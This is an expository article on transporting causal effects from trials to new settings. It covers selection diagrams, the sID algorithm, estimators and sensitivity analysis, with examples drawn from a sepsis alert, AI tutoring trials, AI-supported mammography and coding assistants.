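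In one model, the alert works equally well for frail and non-frail patients, cutting deaths by 4 points when a nurse is free and by 0.5 when none is. In the other, it helps only frail patients, cutting their deaths by 8 points when a nurse is free and by 1 point when none is. The source trial gives the same results in both models, because half of the patients in each of its groups are frail. The target's records are also the same, because the models differ only in what the alert does and the target has never used it. Yet the alert would cut deaths at the target by 1.55 points in the first model and by 0.5 in the second. The hospitals could solve this by recording frailty, since nurse cover and frailty together are s-admissible.

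### The complete algorithm

With more variables, it becomes hard to see which rules to apply and in what order. An analyst who fails to find a derivation may have missed one, or none may exist. Pearl and Bareinboim's earlier step-by-step procedure could not always distinguish these cases, because it missed some transportable effects. In their 2013 paper, Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm, sID, that determines whether a derivation exists.

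The analyst supplies the treatment, the outcome and the selection diagram. The algorithm assumes that observational and experimental data are available from the source, and observational data from the target. It works on symbols, so the analyst can run it before anyone collects data.

The algorithm first discards variables that can't affect the outcome. It then sorts the rest into groups whose members share hidden common causes, either directly or through a chain of other members. This breaks the effect in the target into a product of smaller factors, one for each group. A factor can be obtained if the source's experimental result applies unchanged or if the target's own records determine it. If every factor can be obtained, the algorithm combines them into a transport formula. Otherwise, it reports failure and returns the part of the diagram where it failed.

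Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns is correct if the diagram is. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. So if the algorithm fails, the diagram and these kinds of data cannot determine the effect. Bareinboim and Pearl also show that the three rules of do-calculus, together with ordinary probability theory, are enough to derive any formula that exists.

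When the derivation fails, the analyst can make a stronger assumption than a diagram can express, for example that frailty does not change how much the alert helps. The analyst can also measure something new. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) addresses the older problem of finding an effect within one population, and locates the obstacle using the part of the diagram that a similar algorithm returns.

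In Bareinboim and Pearl's problem, the obstacle is a structure they call an s-hedge. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other, each connected by hidden common causes. The larger group includes the treatment, while the smaller one leaves it out, affects the outcome and has an S node pointing into it. In the example with U, the larger group is X and Y, and the smaller one is Y alone.

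Running the algorithm is safer than looking for this structure by eye. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023) gives a counterexample to the published rule for spotting hedges in a single population, and Bareinboim and Pearl modelled their own rule on that one. The algorithm for the single-population problem remains sound and complete.

The theory assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring in the target's data, including combinations in which the patient received the treatment. This assumption can fail for new AI tools. The algorithm can still return the second transport formula, which contains the term P*(z | x), for a hospital that has never switched the tool on. The formula is correct, but the hospital can't use it until it has run a pilot. Even when all the data exist, estimating each term from a limited number of patients is a separate problem.

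### Combining several studies

Data fusion extends the theory to several source studies, each of which may differ from the target in its own way. As Pearl proposed, it takes from each study only the parts that also hold in the target, instead of averaging the results as a meta-analysis does.

Suppose an alert affects deaths only through response time, and two hospitals have tested it. At hospital A, the alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour by 40 percentage points. Many infections there resist the usual antibiotics, so prompt treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by only 2 points, and the alert cut the death rate by 0.8 points. At hospital B, the alert raised the share treated within an hour by only 10 points, but prompt treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 points, so the alert cut the death rate by 1 point.

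The target's staff work like those at A, and its infections are like those at B. The analyst can take the effect on response time from A and the risk at each response time from B:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P_B(y | w, do(x)) P_A(w | do(x))

Here W is response time. The predicted reduction in deaths is 40% of 10 points, or 4 points. Any weighted average of the two trials would lie between 0.8 and 1 point, so a meta-analysis would miss most of the benefit. Neither trial alone would be enough to predict the effect in the target, because each differs from it in one of the two mechanisms.

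*Generalizability in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, 2014) extends the complete algorithm to several sources, including ones where researchers can experiment on only some variables. Later work generalised it further. The version that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) builds on uses a source's experiment directly for a factor only if the diagram separates that factor from the source's S nodes.

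Most of this theory treats the people in each dataset as independent draws from a fixed population. Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, develop a framework that does not require this. In their opening example, a manufacturer wants to replace one step in a three-step production process. It has to predict how the whole process will perform, using a time series from the old process and separate test results for the new step. An organisation that replaces one AI model with another in an existing workflow has a similar problem. The framework reproduces standard transport results, but Rabel and Runge say only that their method is "likely" to be complete for combining several sources.

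Data fusion is harder when each dataset covers different variables, as hospital records often do. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that do-calculus is incomplete in this case, even within one population. In the paper's example, X affects W, Z affects T, and a hidden variable affects both X and Z. One dataset covers X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. The task is to determine how W and T are related, though no dataset contains both.

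The data determine P(w, t), which an analyst can calculate as Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, t). The data include P(x, t), but no dataset shows W and X together, so the analyst has to find values of P(w | x) that satisfy the equations P(z, w) = Σ_x P(w | x) P(x, z). These equations can have many solutions, but they all give the same P(w, t).

No sequence of do-calculus steps can reach this result. With yes-or-no variables, each derivation gives a single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the family of models that Kivva and colleagues use for their proof, such a formula would have to divide by the strength of the association between X and Z. That strength can be zero, which makes the formula undefined even though the data still determine the answer. This does not affect the 2013 completeness theorem, which assumes data on all the measured variables in both settings.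 But when an analyst combines partial records from several hospitals, failing to find a do-calculus derivation does not prove that the data can't determine the answer.

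## Estimating a transported effect, and how well such estimates hold up

A transport formula requires exact values for its terms, but the analyst has to estimate them because a trial has a limited number of patients, who differ in many ways at once. The methods below cover the most common case, in which the settings differ only in people's characteristics before treatment. They need individual records from the trial but only people's characteristics from the target, so a hospital that has never run an alert can use them.

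### The assumptions in statistical terms

Statisticians usually describe this problem with two potential outcomes for each patient, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. Let Z stand for all the characteristics that both datasets record. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) among patients with Z = z is τ(z) in the target and τ₁(z) in the trial.

The trial itself must first be valid. It must assign treatment at random, and each recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the treatment the patient received. Degtiar and Rose add that the treatment and outcome must mean the same thing in both settings, that treating one person must not affect another, and that being in the study must not change the treatment's effect.

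That last condition is doubtful for AI tools, because nurses who know researchers are watching may respond faster. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) shows that an analyst can still find the effect under usual care if participation and treatment do not interact. For example, if being watched prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients both with and without the alert, the difference between the two groups stays the same. But if being watched mainly makes nurses take alerts seriously, the trial overstates the benefit.

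The next assumption is that τ₁(z) = τ(z) for every z, meaning that people with the same measured characteristics benefit equally, on average, in both settings. It fails if such people differ between settings in some unmeasured effect modifier. The assumption is weaker than s-admissibility, which requires the outcomes themselves to match, with and without treatment. For example, a hospital with older equipment might lose more patients with or without an alert, but still get the same benefit from the alert.

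Even this weaker version is hard to satisfy. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness* (2024), which deals with job-training centres, gives three reasons: sites differ in their clients' unmeasured traits, in the other programmes open to the control group, and in the surrounding community. All three have counterparts in hospitals. For instance, an alert adds less where doctors already use a good paper checklist.

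The remaining assumption is overlap, meaning every kind of person in the target has some chance of being in the trial. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI products. A two-week experiment on a coding agent might cover routine debugging, but users may later adopt the agent for moving code between systems. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of the tasks in the experiment, but it can't recover the effect on tasks the experiment didn't include, however much data the company collected. Among other things, Degtiar and Rose advise narrowing the target in such cases to the people the study represents.

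### Three estimators

Suppose the trial has n participants, each with probability e (usually 1/2) of getting the treatment, and the analyst has a sample of m people from the target.

Weighting makes the trial participants resemble the target. Each participant gets a weight, w(z), equal to how common their characteristics are in the target divided by how common they are in the trial. The estimate is the weighted difference between the treated and untreated groups:

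τ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(zᵢ) [xᵢyᵢ/e − (1 − xᵢ)yᵢ/(1 − e)]

Here x is 1 for treated participants and 0 for the others. When there are too many combinations of characteristics to count, the analyst pools the two datasets and fits a model of the probability π(z) that a record comes from the trial. The weight is then (n/m) × (1 − π(z))/π(z). Analysts can use similar weights to estimate a prediction model's accuracy at a site with no recorded outcomes.

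In the earlier sepsis alert example, nurses were free on 80% of wards at the source and 30% at the target. Patients with a free nurse therefore get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the others get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The alert prevented 4 deaths per 100 patients in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the weighted estimate is 0.8 × 0.375 × 4 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.5 = 1.55 deaths prevented per 100 patients. The transport formula gives the same result.

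Outcome modelling, also called the g-formula, leaves the participants unweighted. The analyst uses the trial data to fit two models, μ̂₁(z) for outcomes with the treatment and μ̂₀(z) for outcomes without it. They then apply both models to everyone in the target sample and average the differences:

τ̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ [μ̂₁(zⱼ) − μ̂₀(zⱼ)]

This estimate is usually steadier, but it is wrong if the models are wrong. It can also hide a lack of overlap, because a fitted model gives predictions even for kinds of people who were never in the trial.

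The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome models and adds a weighted correction for their errors in the trial:

τ̂ = (1/m) Σⱼ [μ̂₁(zⱼ) − μ̂₀(zⱼ)] + (1/n) Σᵢ w(zᵢ) [xᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂₁(zᵢ))/e − (1 − xᵢ)(yᵢ − μ̂₀(zᵢ))/(1 − e)]

Suppose the analyst's outcome models ignore nurse cover and predict the trial's average benefit, 3.3 deaths per 100, for everyone. That is 0.7 too low for patients with a free nurse and 2.8 too high for the rest. With the right weights, the correction is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 2.8 = −1.75, which brings the estimate to 1.55. If the outcome models are right, their errors average zero whatever the weights. The estimator therefore approaches the right answer in large samples if either the outcome models or the weights are correct. Like the other two estimators, it does not protect against an unmeasured modifier.

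### What extreme weights cost

When some kinds of people are rare in the trial but common in the target, a few participants get most of the weight, which makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give as precise an estimate. The table shows what happens in a trial of 1,000 patients if 70% of the target's patients have no free nurse.

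| Trial patients without a free nurse | Weight on each of them | Weight on each of the others | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.38 | 390 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.32 | 101 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.30 | 20 |

In the bottom row, ten patients determine 70% of the result, so a trial of 1,000 people provides about as much information about the target as a trial of 20.

The loss can be nearly as bad in real data. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed three experiments with welfare-to-work programmes at 59 American sites, weighting the participants at each site to resemble all 69,399 people in the experiments. The median sample size at a site fell from 729 to an effective 181, and the smallest effective sample was 18. The weighting method accepts some imbalance to avoid extreme weights, and here it removed 80% of the imbalance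 between the sites' treated groups and the target.

Other estimators also have this problem. In a simulation based on the same experiments, Lu and colleagues found that outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator had errors about ten times as large as those of the weighting methods. They traced the larger errors to poor overlap between some sites and the target.

The choice of characteristics also affects precision. Mehrotra and colleagues simulated a treatment with an effect of 70 in the source and 40 in the target, and applied outcome modelling with different sets of variables. The estimates were right on average whenever the set included the necessary effect modifiers. Adding other causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, while adding a variable that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome made them less precise. A hospital should therefore record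 what makes sepsis patients more likely to die before it records what most obviously distinguishes it from the trial site. Degtiar and Rose point out that leaving out a real modifier is usually a worse mistake than including an unnecessary variable, because it biases the estimate.

### A simulated trial of AI-assisted code review

In *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026) apply two of these estimators to an imagined trial of whether generative AI helps programmers find defects during code review. Students and junior programmers are easier to recruit than senior ones, and they may also gain more from the AI's suggestions. If they do, a trial made up mostly of beginners would exaggerate the benefit for the profession as a whole.

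The simulation creates 1,000 programmers with about 10 years of experience on average. The chance of joining the trial falls with experience, so about 175 take part, and chance decides which of them use AI. The benefit shrinks as experience grows, steeply at first and then more slowly. Averaged over the target population, the true effect is 16.7 on an artificial scale of performance. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times and compared four methods:

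- The plain difference between the trial's two groups greatly overestimated the effect.
- A linear regression that let the effect vary with experience came closer, but was still too high.
- Weighting gave estimates centred near the true effect, but they varied widely from run to run.
- Outcome modelling was the most accurate and the most consistent.

Frattini and colleagues say the regression failed because it assumed the benefit changes in a straight line with experience. But their outcome modelling also fits straight lines, one for each group. It more likely succeeded because it averages over the experience of programmers in the target, which the regression as they describe it does not do.

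The simulated data satisfy all the assumptions by construction. Experience is the only effect modifier, everyone has some chance of joining, and the treatment is the same for everyone. The results show that the estimators work under those conditions, but not whether AI helps real reviewers. Even so, if a trial already has many students, adding a few senior engineers helps more than adding many more students, for the reason illustrated in the table of weights.

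### Which scale to carry over

Each of these estimators produces a difference in average outcomes. Doctors often carry over a ratio instead, and the two give different predictions when the baseline risk differs. Suppose a treatment lowers deaths from 10% to 6% in a trial, and 20% of untreated patients die at the target:

- Same risk difference (−4 percentage points): deaths fall from 20% to 16%.
- Same risk ratio (0.6): deaths fall from 20% to 12%.

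The trial can't show which prediction is right. Whether a characteristic counts as an effect modifier also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data in which drugs that lower blood pressure multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6, both in patients with a 20% baseline risk and in those with a 1.5% risk. Although the risk ratio was the same, the drugs prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 patients in the first group and 6 in the second.

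*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defends a rule that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed in 1958. Under this rule, researchers compare the numbers of people who have the bad outcome if the treatment lowers a risk, and the numbers who escape it if the treatment raises a risk.

The rule follows from a simple model of how treatments work. Suppose 40% of people have a trait that makes penicillin prevent rheumatic fever in them. Penicillin then prevents 40% of cases whatever the baseline risk, so the risk ratio is 0.6 everywhere. Now suppose 1% of people have an allergy that makes penicillin cause a severe reaction. Of the people who would not have had such a reaction without penicillin, 99% still don't have one with it, so the proportion without a reaction is 0.99 times as large with penicillin as without it everywhere. This reasoning requires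 that the trait or allergy is equally common in both settings and unrelated to the baseline risk, and that the treatment never has the opposite effect.

A sepsis alert may not meet the second of those requirements. In the nurse example, the risk ratio was 0.6 when a nurse was free. When no nurse was free, the baseline risk was higher and the ratio was 0.96, so a hospital would have to carry over a separate ratio for each group.

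Colnet and colleagues prefer the risk difference because it generally requires fewer measurements. An analyst has to adjust only for characteristics that change the difference, while other measures usually require adjusting for everything that affects the outcome and differs between the settings. But they accept that this advantage is limited for yes-or-no outcomes, and give Russian roulette as an example. One round kills a sixth of the people who would otherwise have lived. This raises the risk of death by 17 percentage points in a group where everyone would otherwise have survived, but by only 8 points in a group where half would have died anyway. The survival ratio is 5/6 in both groups.

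An analyst can avoid the choice of effect measure by carrying over the risks with and without treatment separately, then calculating any measure from them. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, explain that this needs a stronger assumption. The analyst must account for everything that affects the outcome and differs between the settings, as in s-admissibility.

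A hospital can test part of that assumption. Degtiar and Rose describe a check in which the analyst weights the trial's untreated patients to resemble the target and compares their outcomes with those of the target's untreated patients. In the nurse example, weighting the trial patients gives a predicted death rate of 12.8% for the target's patients without the alert. If the target's records show twice that rate, the hospitals differ in some way that nurse cover does not explain.

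The target could then use its own death rates and carry over only the effect, but it would again have to choose between risk differences and risk ratios. If twice as many patients died in each group, the alert would prevent 1.55 deaths per 100 patients according to the risk differences and 3.1 according to the risk ratios. Passing the check doesn't prove that the estimated benefit is right either, because in the earlier example with frail patients, two models predicted the same deaths without the alert but different benefits from it.

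### Tests against real results

The best test of a transported estimate would be to run a trial in the target setting and compare the two results. Researchers can imitate this with experiments run at many sites. They use the data from one site to predict the effect at another, then compare the prediction with the effect measured there.

Effects often vary widely between sites. *Leveraging Population Outcomes to Improve the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2021) describes an American job-training programme tested at 16 sites in the late 1980s. The programme raised earnings by $1,240 on average, but site estimates ranged from a loss of $5,210 in Butte, Montana, to a gain of $3,030 in Providence, Rhode Island. Some of that range is noise, since Butte had few participants. Still, a policymaker who saw only the Butte results could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who saw only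 the Providence results.

Lu and colleagues estimated how much of such variation comes from differences between participants. Their data had 23 characteristics per person, including past earnings, education and number of children. They adjusted the results to give every site the same mix of people, which should make the effects more alike if these characteristics explain the variation. The standard deviation of the effect on employment fell only from 6.0 percentage points to 5.7, so the measured characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation. The 5.7 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3.6 to 8.3, so the true share could be larger. The rest could come from differences between sites, such as how they ran the programme, or from unrecorded traits.

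The adjustment explained more in Moving to Opportunity, an experiment in five American cities that gave vouchers to families in public housing so they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. According to *A novel decomposition to explain heterogeneity in observational and randomized studies* (2022), earlier research found that family characteristics and use of the vouchers partly explained why the effects on teenagers' mental health differed between cities. The schools the children attended may also have mattered.

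Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, ran the most direct test of how well such estimates hold up. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they took the full data from one site and only participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political ideology, from the other. They used these to calculate an interval that should contain the second site's result 95% of the time.

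Intervals that ignored the differences between sites contained the target's result too rarely, and so did intervals that adjusted for those differences by weighting or with a doubly robust estimator. The adjusted intervals sometimes did worse than the unadjusted ones because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's result.

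This should have been an easy case, because the laboratories tried to use the same materials and procedures, whereas hospitals differ far more in how they use an AI tool. On the other hand, basic facts about a person may predict their response to a psychology experiment less well than the severity of an illness predicts a patient's response to treatment. Jin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a multi-site dataset in which adjusted estimates were right on average across sites. This is compatible with their own results because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but a hospital that uses a single estimate is exposed to all of that estimate's error.

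A transported effect can differ from the effect found in a target trial even when the transport has not failed. *Comparing randomized trials* (2026) shows that this can happen solely because taking part in a trial changed outcomes differently in the two trials. The two effects agree under an additional condition, for example that taking part does not change the effect of treatment.

These results support a criticism that the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright made in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). Randomization lets researchers estimate an effect without knowing what else influences the outcome. Using the result elsewhere requires that knowledge, because treatments work only in combination with other conditions, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. For example, if every ward in a trial had an available nurse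 and a fast pharmacy, the trial would not show that the alert depends on them.

Analysts can draw a selection diagram without knowing what the mechanisms are, because it only shows where they may differ. But the diagram still has to include the support factors, and evidence from welfare programmes suggests that the usual list of personal characteristics leaves out most of what matters.

Another reply is that a hospital relying on observational studies or its managers' judgement makes the same assumptions and starts from a less reliable estimate. On this view, the criticism is a reason to combine trials with other evidence. Chou and colleagues take that position, citing Deaton and Cartwright. They call experiments the gold standard for how people respond to something new, but think organisations rely on them too much when they base decisions on experiments alone. They recommend recording the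 user population, the AI model's version and the intermediate steps the tool was supposed to change, so that others can judge whether a result carries over.

### Sensitivity analysis for an unmeasured modifier

Trials and hospital records rarely contain the same variables. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* notes that analysts usually adjust for the ones that appear in both. They can therefore leave out an important effect modifier because one source did not record it. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong a missing modifier would have to be to change the decision.

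The simplest version needs two numbers. Suppose some patients have an unrecorded trait U, such as frailty. Let δ be the number of additional deaths per 100 that the alert prevents in patients with U, compared with otherwise similar patients without it. Let p be the share of patients with U in the trial, after weighting, and p* the share in the target. If δ is the same for all kinds of patients, then:

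true benefit = transported estimate + δ × (p* − p)

The analyst doesn't know δ or the shares, but can try a range of values. This table starts from the estimate of 1.55 deaths prevented per 100 patients and covers cases where U is less common in the target.

| Extra benefit for patients with U (δ) | U is 10 points less common | 25 points less common | 50 points less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per 100 | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
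| 4 per 100 | 1.15 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| 8 per 100 | 0.75 | −0.45 | −2.45 |

Negative numbers mean that the alert would increase deaths. The benefit disappears when δ times the difference in shares reaches 1.55. A hospital that would adopt the alert only if it prevented at least 1 death per 100 would change its decision once the product exceeded 0.55.

If δ or the shares vary between groups of patients, the analyst applies the formula to each group. In the earlier frailty example, the alert helped only frail patients. Among patients with a free nurse, half were frail in the trial and none were frail in the target. The alert prevented 8 deaths per 100 frail patients in this group, which made up 30% of the target, so the correction is 0.3 × 8 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.2. Among patients without a free nurse, frailty was more common in the target than in the trial, which adds back 0.15. The result is 0.5,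 the true benefit in that example.

The calculation is easy, but it is hard to judge which values are plausible. One approach is to compare the missing trait with a measured one. Having a nurse available raised the benefit by 3.5 deaths per 100, and nurse cover differed by 50 percentage points between the hospitals, so adjusting for it lowered the estimate by 1.75. An unmeasured trait that mattered as much and worked in the same direction would therefore eliminate the remaining benefit. The hospital's staff would have to judge whether such a trait could exist.

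Jin and colleagues offer a way to base this judgement on data. In the psychology experiments, sites that differed more in measured characteristics also tended to differ more in ways that those characteristics didn't explain. With both kinds of difference expressed in standard deviations, the unexplained one was usually the smaller of the two. An analyst can therefore use the measured difference as a rough upper limit:

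transported estimate ± (typical measured difference) × (standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome)

The typical difference is the square root of the average squared difference in means, each expressed in standard deviations. For most hypotheses, these intervals contained the target's result about 95% of the time, and they were much narrower than worst-case intervals. Data on other hypotheses from the same sites helped set the width more precisely.

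For a sepsis alert, the intervals would probably be too wide to use. The difference in death rates between two equal groups is the average of a value assigned to each patient: +2 or −2 for those who die, depending on their group, and 0 for survivors. If about 9% of patients die, these values have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Even if the hospitals' measured characteristics differed by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the interval would extend about 6 deaths per 100 patients either side of an estimated benefit of 1.55 fewer deaths per 100.

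The method also assumes that sites differ because of many small, chance factors, which affect measured and unmeasured characteristics alike. Jin and colleagues warn that this may not hold if, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A hospital with a slow pharmacy or too few nurses differs from the trial site in one large, specific way. Knowing that its patients are similar in age and diagnoses to those in the trial is then little help in predicting how well the alert will work there.

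## Trials of AI tools: whether their effects carry over

Weighting can make a trial's patients resemble those of another hospital, but it can't correct for that hospital having a slower pharmacy. An analyst therefore has to know what kind of gap exists between the trial and its target before choosing a method. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) use much the same four categories of gap as Degtiar and Rose, and add the assumption each one requires for a result to carry over.

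| Dimension | Assumption | Can reweighting close a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Among people with the same measured characteristics, joining the trial is unrelated to how much they benefit | Yes, for recorded characteristics and kinds of people that the trial included |
| Treatment | The treatment in the trial and the one in the target have the same average effect | No |
| Outcome | The average effect is the same on the outcome in the trial and the one that matters in the target | No |
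| Context | Place and time affect the outcome only through measured features | Only if those features varied within the trial |

The same feature can count as a difference in people or in context, depending on the trial. Egami and Hartman give the example of an experiment to raise voter turnout in one safe electoral district. The experiment has no data on close races, so applying its result to a competitive district is a problem of context. If it had covered a whole state with both kinds of district, an analyst could have reweighted the districts.

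Egami and Hartman know of no general way to correct for unrealistic treatments or outcomes after a trial has ended without making stringent assumptions. They advise researchers to design both to be as close as possible to the real ones. Only 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019 contained a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

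### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials reported in 2026 gave students an AI tutor. One found a substantial gain, one a small gain and one a loss.

The substantial gain came from a trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools. They randomly assigned about half the classes within each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. Students in these classes worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had planned, while the other classes kept their usual lessons. The Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move the median student to about the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote the tests and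 scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly assigned one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions for students who had fallen behind. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching. Being assigned to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

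In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a trial across 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

A school that wants to use the two maths results needs to know which differences the researchers measured.

| Possible difference at a new school | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
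|---|---|---|
| Students' earlier maths scores | Measured: stronger students gained more | Measured: no clear variation in the effect |
| Students' grade | Measured: gains in grade 8 but not in grade 7 | Measured: no clear variation in the effect |
| Use of the tool | Measured in hours | Measured in minutes of practice and, in the second year, messages to the tutor |
| On-site help | Not separable: every school had a monitor who charged devices and fixed faults | Not tested separately from the programme |
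| The AI, apart from the rest of the programme | Not separable: no class had the devices and lesson format without Gemini | Not separable: no grade had Khan Academy without Khanmigo |

Reweighting can adjust for differences in grade level between a trial and a new setting. In Sierra Leone, grade 7 classes with Gemini scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than their comparison classes, while grade 8 classes scored 0.35 higher. Two-thirds of the classes were in grade 8. A district with equal numbers of students in both grades would average the two figures and expect a gain of about 0.14 standard deviations. This estimate is uncertain because only 16 classes were in grade 7.

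The gain also depended on earlier maths scores. Each additional standard deviation at the start added about 0.2 to the gain, so students one standard deviation below the Sierra Leonean average would gain only about 0.06. That is close to the result in Tennessee, where the students were also behind, but the match means little because the two groups took different tests and starting level had no clear influence on the gain in Tennessee.

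The difference more plausibly comes from how students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards, and 69% of students in the Gemini classes completed at least the 12 hours the researchers had requested. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI, though they can't rule out some contribution from the tutor.

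The comparison groups also differed. In Sierra Leone, classes without Gemini had ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of the comparison sessions, which left less room for improvement.

Use of a tutor is an intermediate step, like response time after a sepsis alert, so a school could measure it in a short pilot before committing to a full programme. But counting hours of use would not be enough. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which reports a related experiment, found the most encouraging results on a delayed test when the tutor was part of a routine that required students to master each skill, though those gains were only marginally significant.

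Which Tennessee figure a school should use also depends on how much it expects students to participate. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The lower figures include students who left the remedial sessions, often because they had improved. By the last term, 40% of the sample was no longer scheduled for the sessions. A district with similar turnover should plan on the lower figures.

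The university result is harder to reconcile with the others. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in an experiment with 334 university students, so being at university doesn't explain the difference. Those students were preparing for a single exam, whereas the trial with 30 instructors measured final course grades, so both the treatment and the outcome differed.

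Studies also differ on whether restricting the tutor helps students. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered high-school students' scores on later unaided exams, while a version limited to tutoring-style guidance did not. Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own before using the tutor. The two restrictions were different treatments, and reweighting students can't show which one a new course should adopt.

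Researchers have rarely tested whether such findings carry over. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) looked for a demonstration of external validity in educational AI and found none.

### Mammography and the missing comparison

A treatment effect depends as much on the alternative as on the treatment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

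Two radiologists read each scan in Sweden's usual practice, but in some countries, including the United States, one radiologist usually does. A country of that kind wants to know a different quantity:

- The trial estimates P(detected | AI support) − P(detected | two readers).
- The country needs P(detected | AI support) − P(detected | one reader).

No woman in the trial was assigned to a single reader without AI. The difference between AI support and a single reader would therefore be unknown even if the country's women matched the Swedish women in age, breast density and everything else, and no reweighting can supply the missing group. AI support would add 10.5 percentage points if a single reader detects 70% of cancers and 15.5 points if a single reader detects 65%, compared with the Swedish gain of 6.7 points.

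These figures also assume that the country would use the AI as it was used in Sweden, where the system sorted scans by risk so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the most suspicious. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer. That is a drop from two readings per scan to about 1.12. In a country that starts with one reading per scan, the same procedure would increase the workload by about 12%. If that country kept one reader for every scan, it would be adopting a different treatment, and the 80.5% might no longer apply.

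The country could first look for the missing figure in its own screening records. The Swedish comparison group might also help, if its records show what the first radiologist decided before the second one read the scan. Using those records would also require assuming that radiologists read the same way whether or not they know a colleague will check the scan, which may not be true.

### Coding assistants and the choice of outcome

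Organisations often measure the first thing a tool changes because it is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. A company that used the activity figure to predict its gain in finished software could overestimate that gain sixfold.

Reweighting the programmers would not close this gap. It could show how much more code a company with more senior staff would write, but to predict releases, the company also has to know how additional code turns into releases. That link may be weak because people still have to review, test and combine the changes, and these steps don't speed up just because the writing does.

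A surrogate index is one way to link early measures to a later outcome. Chou and colleagues describe how analysts estimate the relation from observational data, then apply it to an experiment's early results. This requires the treatment to affect the later outcome only through the early measures, and the relation between those measures and the outcome to be the same in both datasets. Coding assistants could easily break the second condition. If past releases rose in proportion to coding activity, the index would predict 180% more releases from 180% more activity. But once AI writes much of the code, the same amount of activity may represent less finished work than before.

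A company might settle for knowing whether the effect is positive. Egami and Hartman call this sign-generalization, and it needs a weaker assumption than carrying over the size of an effect. Researchers measure several outcomes and assume that the effect on the outcome they care about lies within the range of the measured effects. If all the measured effects are positive, the effect on that outcome is positive too.

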